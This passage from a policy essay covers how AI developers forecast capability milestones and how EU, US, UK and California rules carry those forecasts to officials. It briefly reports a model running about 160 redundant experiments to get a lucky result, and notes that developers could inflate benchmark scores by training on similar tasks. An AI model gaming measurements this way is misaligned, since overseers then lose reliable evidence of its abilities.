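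Errors in the starting point matter less, but they can still shift the forecast date by months. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made its curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Starting Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes instead of 320 would add about a third of a doubling to the forecast, or between one and two months. The correction also slightly slows the recent trend, because it changed the horizons of older models less.

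The measurements are a larger source of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and moving from one end to the other shifts the forecast date by about nine months at the middle doubling time. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar tasks, even by accident. METR also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not have confirmed a 167-hour horizon if a model had reached one.

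### What an early measurement is worth

At the middle doubling time, Opus 4.6 should have had a horizon of about eight hours at release. METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes. An Anthropic employee who had seen this result before the release could have moved the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon from September 2027 to June 2027 while outsiders were still using the old date. At the slowest doubling time, the date would have moved five months earlier.

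Outsiders' forecasts can go out of date very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes predictions that a forecaster, who now works at METR, made when Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon. The older trend then implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, new results made the forecaster's predictions for software engineering look much too conservative.

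But a single new result can mislead an insider too. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, slightly below the middle trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that a few tasks suited to the model's strengths had caused most of the difference. A developer with an unexpectedly high score should therefore run more tests before changing its forecast.

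### Asking the staff

Anthropic relies on judgement, for example, to forecast when its models will cross its threshold for automated research. The company would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, such as by doubling its pace. Because models now score near the maximum on most of the research tasks used to test them, Anthropic has increasingly relied on its staff's opinions.

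The surveys have been small. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic asked seven researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and none thought it could. Even if a quarter of its researchers had thought so, a random sample of seven would have included none of them about 13% of the time. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked heavy users how much more productive the model made them. The median answer was about twice as productive and the mean was more than three times, so a few people must have reported very large gains.

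Anthropic surveyed 16 people for its *System Card* (2026) on Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could be a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 in the company's job grades) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. This is a short-range capability forecast, but a coarse one, because the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

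METR, which reviewed the survey, also thought its wording could make employees understate the model's abilities. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table's heading mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 first answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

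Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. This time Anthropic did not follow up, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. It concluded that the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace these employees. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this was the wrong test, because the results were also consistent with the model being able to replace them. His objection is strong, because to rule out the threshold, Anthropic would need answers that would be surprising if the model had crossed it.

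Employees' estimates of their own productivity may be wrong in the other direction. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a fourfold gain reported in the Mythos Preview system card. Taken literally, the figure would mean that the model helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff work four times as many hours. The post argues that a real gain of this size would justify expecting advanced AI much sooner, but that Anthropic probably did not mean the figure literally.

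A wider survey that METR (2026) published in May gives another reason for caution. Respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. An official who reads a staff survey therefore has to allow for the possibility that people exaggerate how productive a model makes them, and that a leading question makes them too sceptical that it could replace a colleague.

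Anthropic could easily collect more answers, since it has surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude. But it gives the surveys less weight than its everyday experience with the models. After talking to employees and observing their work, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its risk policy, judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, so it published examples of the model's mistakes. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement.

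Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) combined such judgement with a trend. The model scored 162.1 on the company's capability index, above the old trend line but statistically no different from the 161.3 of Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no further change in pace, and its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling, so it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It applied the same two tests to Mythos 5.1 in September and reached the same conclusion.

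### Putting a probability on the forecast

The developer still has to turn its curves and opinions into a probability. A simple way is to weight the trends that seem plausible. A developer that found METR's three doubling times equally likely would give a two-in-three chance of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027, because two of the three, projected from Opus 4.5, reach that horizon before then. It should then widen its range of dates to allow for measurement error.

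A developer forecasting a score can estimate its uncertainty from its past errors. It finds these errors by repeating the procedure for older models, using only the data it had before each one existed, and comparing the predictions with the results. Suppose the developer in the invented forecast of December 2026 expects its next model to complete 55 of the 100 network-intrusion tasks, and its past errors had a standard deviation of ten points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a 69% chance of completing at least half of the tasks, which the developer could round to the 70% it gave the official. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance would be about 60%.

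Past errors are a poor guide if the developer has just changed its training methods, because those errors came from models trained the old way. The developer can try the new methods on a few small models and widen the forecast range if the results depart from the old curve. It again has to judge how much to widen the range, so two careful teams with the same data could send an official noticeably different probabilities.

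## The laws and agreements that carry forecasts to governments

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the clearest written request for capability forecasts. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. American and British officials mostly receive information about models that already exist, although in 2024 the US government proposed collecting companies' training plans every quarter.

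The Code supplements the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

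Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that deals with forecasts. Meta is not on the list. It still has to manage systemic risks, but no article of the Act specifically requires it to estimate when it will reach its next risk tier.

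### Estimates of the next risk tier

Each signatory writes a safety framework that describes its risk tiers and the safeguards it would need at each one. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the signatory must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It makes a separate estimate for each systemic risk with tiers. Four risks must have tiers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. A complete framework should therefore contain at least four estimates, which should also cover models that the signatory plans to use only internally.

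The wording leaves developers a lot of freedom. They only have to give the dates they "reasonably foresee", and they may give either a range or a probability distribution. If a developer wrote "between six months and four years", an official could not tell whether six months was a remote possibility or the most likely outcome. The developer must also justify its estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, which the official can then question.

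Developers also define their own tiers, so their forecast dates are hard to compare. Suppose one company's next cyber tier is a model that helps amateurs break into websites, and another's is a model that can attack a power grid without human help. The first company will probably report an earlier date even if the two companies' models are equally capable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, describes this as a general problem for the AI Office, which is enforcing rules that depend on definitions it has little power over and cannot easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices behind safety claims visible, such as when a company decides to stop testing, without dictating them.

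Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to every update, within five business days of the company confirming it. A framework or update is confirmed once it has received the approvals required by the company's own rules. If researchers change their forecast in March and the board approves the new framework in May, the five days start in May.

Signatories promise to keep the framework up to date. They must review it every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Twelve months is a long time for a forecast of this kind. Suppose a developer estimates in January that it will reach the next tier in a year, and its rate of progress then doubles, roughly as METR found at Anthropic. It would reach the tier in about six months, halfway to the next scheduled review. Each update must include a version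 number, a date and a changelog explaining what the company changed and why. An official who kept the old versions could see how far the estimate had moved.

Recital (d) of the Code makes it easier for developers to be candid because it treats information about future developments and business activities as subject to change. If a developer forecasts that it will reach a new tier in June and reaches it in March, its forecast was wrong, but it has not broken a promise. The recital does not excuse forecasts that the developer never believed.

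Measure 3.5 of the Code also asks developers to make their "best efforts" to collect evidence for their estimates once a model is on the market. They can use customer feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of software repositories and online forums. These sources may show that users have got more out of a model than the developer's testers did, for example by building a better scaffold. If a customer's tools take a model past a tier it didn't reach in the developer's tests, the developer needs to change both its safeguards and its next estimate.

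### Plans for later models

The AI Office gets a second set of forward-looking information in the Model Report, a safety document that signatories write for each advanced model. Under Measure 7.3(4), the developer gives a high-level description of the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to improve the model over the next six months. It also describes how the capabilities and propensities of future versions and more advanced models may differ from those of its current models, and any new safeguards it intends to add. The developer does not have to give a probability, and the measure sets no time limit other than the six months, so "better at long programming tasks" would arguably be an adequate description of how capabilities may differ.

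Measure 7.5 may be more useful for forecasting. Under it, developers report changes that matter for managing systemic risk, such as designs that need much less computation and scaling laws that suggest new ways of improving capabilities. An official would then learn about some of the unpublished methods that Belfield's list and Charnock and colleagues' questions leave out.

The Model Report arrives late. Developers don't have to provide it until they put the model on the market, when the model may have been in internal use for months. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days after that. In the meantime it provides an interim report, which must include the changes under Measure 7.5 but not the six-month plans. An official could therefore learn about the plans up to three weeks after the launch.

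Developers update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if they will put a more capable one on the market within a month. The AI Office may therefore be working from plans more than six months old just before a major release.

### The meeting of March 2026

The Code allows developers to use aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates that they produce together. The AI Office discussed how this might work on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a proposal to require estimates of when future systems may exceed the highest tier reached so far. The Code already required these estimates, so the new element was the use of structured forecasting to produce them, possibly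 with an aggregate forecast for the whole industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, presented at the meeting. One idea was for developers to answer a common set of questions twice a year, with their answers anonymised and pooled. It was still unclear how often developers should forecast and how taking part would relate to compliance with the Code.

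Answering twice a year would be a clear improvement on an annual review, but the answers could not replace the estimates in a company's framework, because under Measure 1.1(2)(c) each developer estimates when it will itself have a more dangerous model. If one company expected to have such a model in five months, an industry median of 14 months would be a poor substitute for its own estimate. An aggregate forecast could still help that company notice that its view was unusual and prompt it to explain why.

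The July meeting dealt with other parts of the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained how analysing the way people use a model can support monitoring and risk assessment. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German account of the same meeting, links this to Measure 3.5, which also supports the timeline estimates. Neither account reports a decision on aggregate forecasts.

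The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a developer might advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses are another reason for the AI Office to know several companies' timelines, because if one developer reaches a tier early, the others could change what they do.

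### What developers have published

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, includes a model answer to Measure 1.1(2)(c). In the section "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", the developer states the probability that it will exceed its current highest tier within a given number of months. It then gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast and explains its justification, assumptions and uncertainties. METR used cyberattacks as the example and left the numbers blank.

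The percentiles are useful because they show when the safeguards have to be ready. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of passing the tier within four months, a 50% chance within 11 and a 90% chance within 30. METR's example cyber tier requires strong protection against theft before the developer builds a model that passes the tier. If that protection takes nine months to build and the developer starts today, the chance that it passes the tier before the protection is ready is between 10% and 50%. A developer that planned only for the median would think it had two months to spare.

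METR also gives an example of a precisely defined tier, in which a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An official could later check whether such a model existed. METR does not present the template as a standard, and the November 2025 version warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. That version kept the section on timelines and added requirements from California's safety law.

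xAI (2026) published a much less specific framework, which took effect on 30 June. It mentions "forecasting of general trends" as one of several ways to gather information about a risk, and refers to risk tiers without defining them. It gives no date or probability for reaching the next tier of any risk. The section on monitoring closely follows the first part of Measure 3.5, on checking whether risks are still acceptable, but leaves out the next sentence of the Code, which is about gathering information for timeline estimates.

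xAI may still be complying with the Code. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. xAI may have given the AI Office an unredacted version containing its estimates. But unless xAI publishes its forecasts, researchers and the public can't compare them with what later happens.

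*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. The company has a March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. To use that target to forecast when OpenAI's models will reach a given risk tier, an official would need to know how likely the company thinks it is to meet the target and which of its tiers such a system would reach.

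Anthropic came closer to publishing a tier forecast with its staff survey on Mythos Preview. The answers had a date, a probability and a link to a company threshold, but they covered only one risk and one quarter. The survey was also about improving an existing model, whereas Measure 1.1(2)(c) would include models that Anthropic had not yet trained.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent review of twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%. The review came out five months after the Code, before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for these models, so some frameworks may have improved since. Frameworks also change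 quickly. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the Code with an xAI framework from August 2025, which xAI replaced within a year.

### How far the AI Office can insist

The AI Office used its enforcement powers within weeks of gaining them in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the office's first formal requests for information to 29 August, but Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives 24 August. Some requests concerned developers' security, external evaluations and monitoring of models on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither account mentions a request for timeline estimates.

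Article 91 of the Act would give the AI Office a reasonable basis for such a request, because it lets the Office require documents and any further information needed to assess whether a developer is complying. If a signatory relies on the Code but its framework contains no estimates, the Office can ask for them and for the reasoning behind them. If a company hasn't signed, the Office would first have to show that it needed a forecast to judge how well the company was managing systemic risks. The company could reply that evaluations of its existing models were enough.

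A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine would be hard to impose over a forecast, because an event that the developer called 20% likely can happen even if the forecast was honest. The AI Office would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that the developer's researchers had put the chance at 70%.

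If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Depending on their access, these teams could see the unreleased test scores and training plans behind a forecast, much as METR's staff did at Anthropic.

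### The United States

The US government came closest to requiring regular reports in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a quarterly reporting rule. Companies would have had to report if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or developing a very large computing cluster, or if they planned to start either within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions about their training plans, their protection of the finished models and their safety test results.

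Officials receiving these reports would have had to forecast the model's capabilities themselves, as with the training notices under President Biden's executive order. A six-month window would also have missed runs that companies planned to start later. The bureau never finalized the rule, which was still pending when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

Federal arrangements since then have focused more on access to models. CAISI's predecessor signed the first voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which provided access to major new models before and after release. An executive order of June 2026 also dealt with early access. An official who tests a model two months before its release gets two months' notice, but learns nothing about the developer's next model unless the company volunteers the information. Because the testing agreements are voluntary, the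 government and developers could add a forecast to them without a new law.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It includes no request for capability forecasts, but the auditor could check how a company prepares its forecasts if the company allowed it.

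State law is more demanding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

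SB 53 doesn't require developers to predict when they will reach a higher tier, but its summaries can help officials make forecasts because they cover models that the public has not seen. If three successive summaries describe growing risks from automated research, the trend is a warning even if no summary contains a prediction. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that includes an honest forecast in its framework should therefore be protected if the forecast turns out wrong.

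New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and neither duty requires a capability forecast.

A developer could write one framework for both Europe and California, as in METR's November template. The California law would require it to publish the framework but not the timelines it gives the AI Office, so it would have to decide whether to publish those too. The simplest solution would be to leave them out of the public version. The AI Office would then have forecasts that officials in the developer's home country did not.

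### The United Kingdom

The UK relies on developers' cooperation. Some of the information behind their forecasts evidently reaches the AI Security Institute, since its November 2026 letter to the prime minister drew on developers' internal estimates. The institute can ask follow-up questions and combine the estimates with its own tests, but a company could stop supplying estimates if it disliked how the institute used them.

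The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which the UK co-hosted, give the UK some basis for asking companies for their forecasts. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to monitor how close their models were to crossing them. Where appropriate, they would also give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details that were too sensitive to publish. A statement that a model is close to a threshold is nearly a forecast, but officials need an expected date for crossing it before they can plan. The UK's claim to these details is weakened because most of the leading companies are American, so their home government is the US.

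A newer agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, is more general and aims for a "human-centred approach" to AI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported in December 2026 that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III invited companies to a meeting in Scotland. An official who wanted a capability forecast with dates would still have to ask each company for one.

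### Legal limits on sharing

Developers often object that forecasts contain trade secrets. In both EU and US law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can give a forecast to an official who has a duty of confidentiality and still meet this test. The risk of losing protection is greater if the company sends the forecast informally to an agency that has not promised to keep it confidential.

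Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality in the EU, and recital (d) applies it to everything that signatories send under the Code. The Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information and use adequate cybersecurity. It may request only the data it strictly needs, and must delete the data once they are no longer needed for the purpose for which it obtained them. The deletion rule could make it harder to check how accurate developers' forecasts are. A forecast for 2028 is most informative in 2028, when it can be compared with the results, so the AI Office should state that it intends to make this comparison when it collects the forecasts.

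Journalists and competitors may also try to obtain forecasts through public-records laws. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. A company therefore has good reason to get a written assurance of privacy before sending a forecast to a federal agency. California exempts the internal-use summaries submitted under SB 53 from its public-records law.

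European and British protection is less absolute. The Commission can refuse to release a document if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. UK law applies a similar public-interest test to commercial information and has a separate exemption for information provided in confidence. A developer might worry that a court or tribunal would consider the public entitled to see a forecast of serious danger.

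Competition law matters most when several developers forecast together. Companies may not exchange information about their future plans in a way that reduces competition between them, and the date of a rival's next major model is commercially valuable. A private report from one company to a regulator is not an exchange between competitors, but it could become part of one if the regulator passed the details on. Removing the companies' names may not be enough, because if two developers contribute and the AI Office publishes their average, each can work out the other's forecast. If the average is 12 months and one company forecast 18, the other must have forecast six. Pooling is safer with more developers and broader questions, and when an independent body publishes only the range or median.

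Securities law became more relevant in 2026. In September, Wright reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the United States, a company can be liable if its share-sale documents contain a material falsehood or leave out a material fact that it needed to include. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that it has a 40% chance of reaching, within a year, a dangerous cyber tier that would force it to delay a product, but its prospectus presents the launch as near certain. Investors who later lose money could use the forecast as evidence against the developer.

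US law gives listed companies some protection for forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Lawyers also advise companies to limit optimistic public statements before an offering, because regulators may see them as an attempt to stimulate demand for the shares. This is a reason to keep forecasts out of public frameworks for a time, but a weaker reason to withhold them from officials. Regulation FD, the US rule against selective disclosure, covers tips to investors and market professionals, so it would not normally apply to a confidential report to a safety agency. Officials who receive the report must not trade on it.

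None of these rules gives a company complete control over what its staff tell a government. Measure 8.3 of the Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, so they should not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities what they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger. A researcher who thought the date in the company's official forecast was much too late might therefore be able to tell the authorities, although a disagreement over dates is not always evidence of danger.

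| Instrument | Forward-looking content | Legal force | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety framework | Estimated date of exceeding the highest risk tier reached, for each risk with tiers | Voluntary Code; the AI Act's duties are binding | AI Office | Summary where necessary, without sensitive commercial information |
| EU Code, Model Report | Development plans for six months; likely differences in later models | As above | AI Office | As above |
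| US reporting proposal (2024) | Large training runs and computing clusters planned within six months | Never in force | Commerce Department | Confidential reports |
| US testing agreements | Early access to new models; no standard forecast | Voluntary | CAISSI | At the discretion of the parties |
| White House accord (2026) | No forecast among its main commitments | Voluntary | No designated recipient for forecasts | Public commitments |
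| California SB 53 | No tier dates; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Binding | Office of Emergency Services | Public framework; confidential summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | No tier dates among its main duties | Binding from January 2027 | State authorities | Public framework |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Monitoring of how close models are to risk thresholds | Voluntary | Public and trusted bodies, including home governments | Partly public |
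| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to share | Voluntary | The institute | At the discretion of the parties |

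## What officials can do with advance warning

Officials can use a capability forecast only if it arrives early enough for them to act on it. The lead times below are rough, and those for hiring and job losses are the least certain.

| Decision | Most useful forecast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve testers and secure computers | Date and main capabilities of the next model | Weeks |
| Hire specialists and build new tests | Next risk tier | Six months to a year |
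| Help banks and utilities fix their software | When attackers could have the capability | About two months for a typical serious flaw, much longer for a whole sector |
| Set a legal threshold | Next risk tier and the pace of improvement in training methods | One to five years |
| Plan for job losses | Capability and speed of adoption | Several years |

Testers may need new equipment as well as available staff. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for the riskier evaluations of its next major model, Astra. A government team without an isolated network would have to build one before it could start testing.

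The two-month figure for a software flaw comes from current practice. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), software makers take two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw found by one of the company's models. Researchers then usually wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so users can install the fix. If there is no fix, they publish 90 days after discovery.

Legislators need much more notice. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026. A compute threshold can go out of date in that time. The low estimate in *The Closing Window* is that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need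 about 4 × 10^23 in three years, far below the AI Act's threshold. Lawmakers who expect this can let an agency change the threshold later, as the Act does.

Job losses are the hardest to plan for, because developers know little about when employers will adopt a new model. An official could use a capability forecast to choose which occupations to watch and then wait for signs of adoption before paying for retraining.

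### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose an official worries that an AI model will become able to attack a country's payment system. Preparing would cost €20m and would avert a €200m loss if the capability arrived. The official thinks the chance of it arriving within a year is 5%. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of €10m, half the cost of preparing, so the official waits. Preparing would make sense only if the chance were above 10%, which is €20m divided by €200m.

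Now suppose a developer offers to warn the official. The developer gives a warning in 80% of cases where the capability is coming (the hit rate) and in 10% of cases where it is not (the false-alarm rate). In 1,000 such cases, the capability would arrive in 50, and the developer would warn of 40 of these. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Of these 135 warnings, 40 would be right, or about 30%. This is well above the 10% threshold for preparing, so the official should prepare after each warning.

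The 135 preparations would cost €2.7bn and the ten arrivals without a warning another €2bn, for a total of €4.7bn, or €4.7m per case. Without the warnings, the official expected to lose €10m per case, so the warnings are worth €5.3m per case. A perfect forecast would be worth €9m per case, because the official would prepare only in the 50 cases where it was necessary.

False alarms steadily reduce this value. Preparing after the 40 correct warnings averts €8bn in losses, enough to pay for 400 preparations. That covers those 40 and another 360 for false alarms, which is a false alarm rate of about 38% across the 950 cases where nothing happens. Above that rate, the warnings are worth nothing, because preparing after every one costs more than ignoring them all.

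Warnings are also worth less when they arrive late. If officials had time to avert only half of the €200m loss, the developer's warnings would be worth €1.3m instead of €5.3m. If they had time to avert only a third, acting on the warnings would cost slightly more than it saved. A developer that waits for more evidence may raise fewer false alarms, but the delay can easily reduce the warnings' value by more than the added accuracy increases it.

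Repeated warnings can also make officials less attentive. Even in this example, where the forecaster is fairly good, about 70% of the warnings are false, and the first three would all be false about a third of the time. An official might understandably stop listening after that, but the warnings would still be worth acting on, and ignoring every second one would lose half their value. Officials can guard against this by deciding in advance how high the probability must be before they act, and by recording correct warnings as well as false alarms. The record would also help them notice a developer that raised false alarms for commercial reasons.

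Some preparations are worth making without any forecast. In the example, the initial estimate of 5% is enough to justify any measure that averts the whole loss for less than €10m. It would also be enough if the possible loss were much larger. With a loss of €2bn, the official should prepare at any probability above 1%.

*The Closing Window* makes a similar argument about measures that would preserve governments' ability to restrain AI development. It considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may not recognise the point of no return. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it would take only a few, so governments would find it much harder to control after training. The paper therefore recommends acting early, at what it considers a relatively small cost. An official who accepts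 this argument would start tracking AI chips without waiting for a developer's forecast, but could still use one to decide when to take more expensive measures.

### Coordinated disclosure

The example assumes that whoever gets the warning can act on it. In practice, a developer may tell a testing centre about a danger to banks that the centre has no power to reduce. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a way to pass such warnings to those who can act on them. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix. They interviewed 66 experts and revised the proposal in response to their criticism.

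The scheme covers "dual-use" capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. For example, a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software can help an attacker break in or help the operator fix the flaws first. The category also includes helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control.

A finder, such as the developer or an independent researcher, first sends evidence of the capability to a coordinator. The coordinator is preferably a government office, with legal protection for people who report to it. It decides which reports are serious and passes those to defenders, the agencies and companies that can respond. Each kind of risk has a lead agency named in advance, and the coordinator convenes a working group for the most serious reports.

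O'Brien and colleagues list many possible responses. A government could test whether similar models have the same capability, press the developer to protect its model from theft, or ask companies that make DNA to screen orders more carefully. It could also use the model to look for weaknesses in infrastructure. The developer could restrict access or pause the model's release.

These measures will come in time only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it. The coordinator therefore has to limit who hears about a report. This is easier when the defenders are a few agencies than when they are thousands of banks and water companies, any of which could leak it.

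Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that feared punishment for staying silent might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one unsure of its legal protection might report too little. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, an American hotline for reporting child sexual abuse material, as a system that has had trouble managing its reports. A coordinator could sort reports more quickly if they included a precise threshold and a probability, as in the invented forecast of network intrusion.

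Coordinated disclosure starts only once a capability exists. But because training becomes cheaper every year, a report about the most advanced model is also a warning about what other developers will soon be able to build. A coordinator could use the same channel to share forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview followed part of this route, but had no single coordinator. The company had given its staff an early version on 24 February, according to the model's system card. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to release it to the public.

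An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities before any external release (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The briefings included the US testing centre, then called CAISI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants. If the briefings began after Anthropic's staff received the model, the officials had at most six weeks' notice.

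About a week before the launch of Anthropic's Mythos, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. The two officials asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC.

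Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On the same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged the heads of large banks to use the model for this purpose. According to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*, the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting when officials called a special one about the model. If the bankers had not heard about the model privately, they had no more notice than the public.

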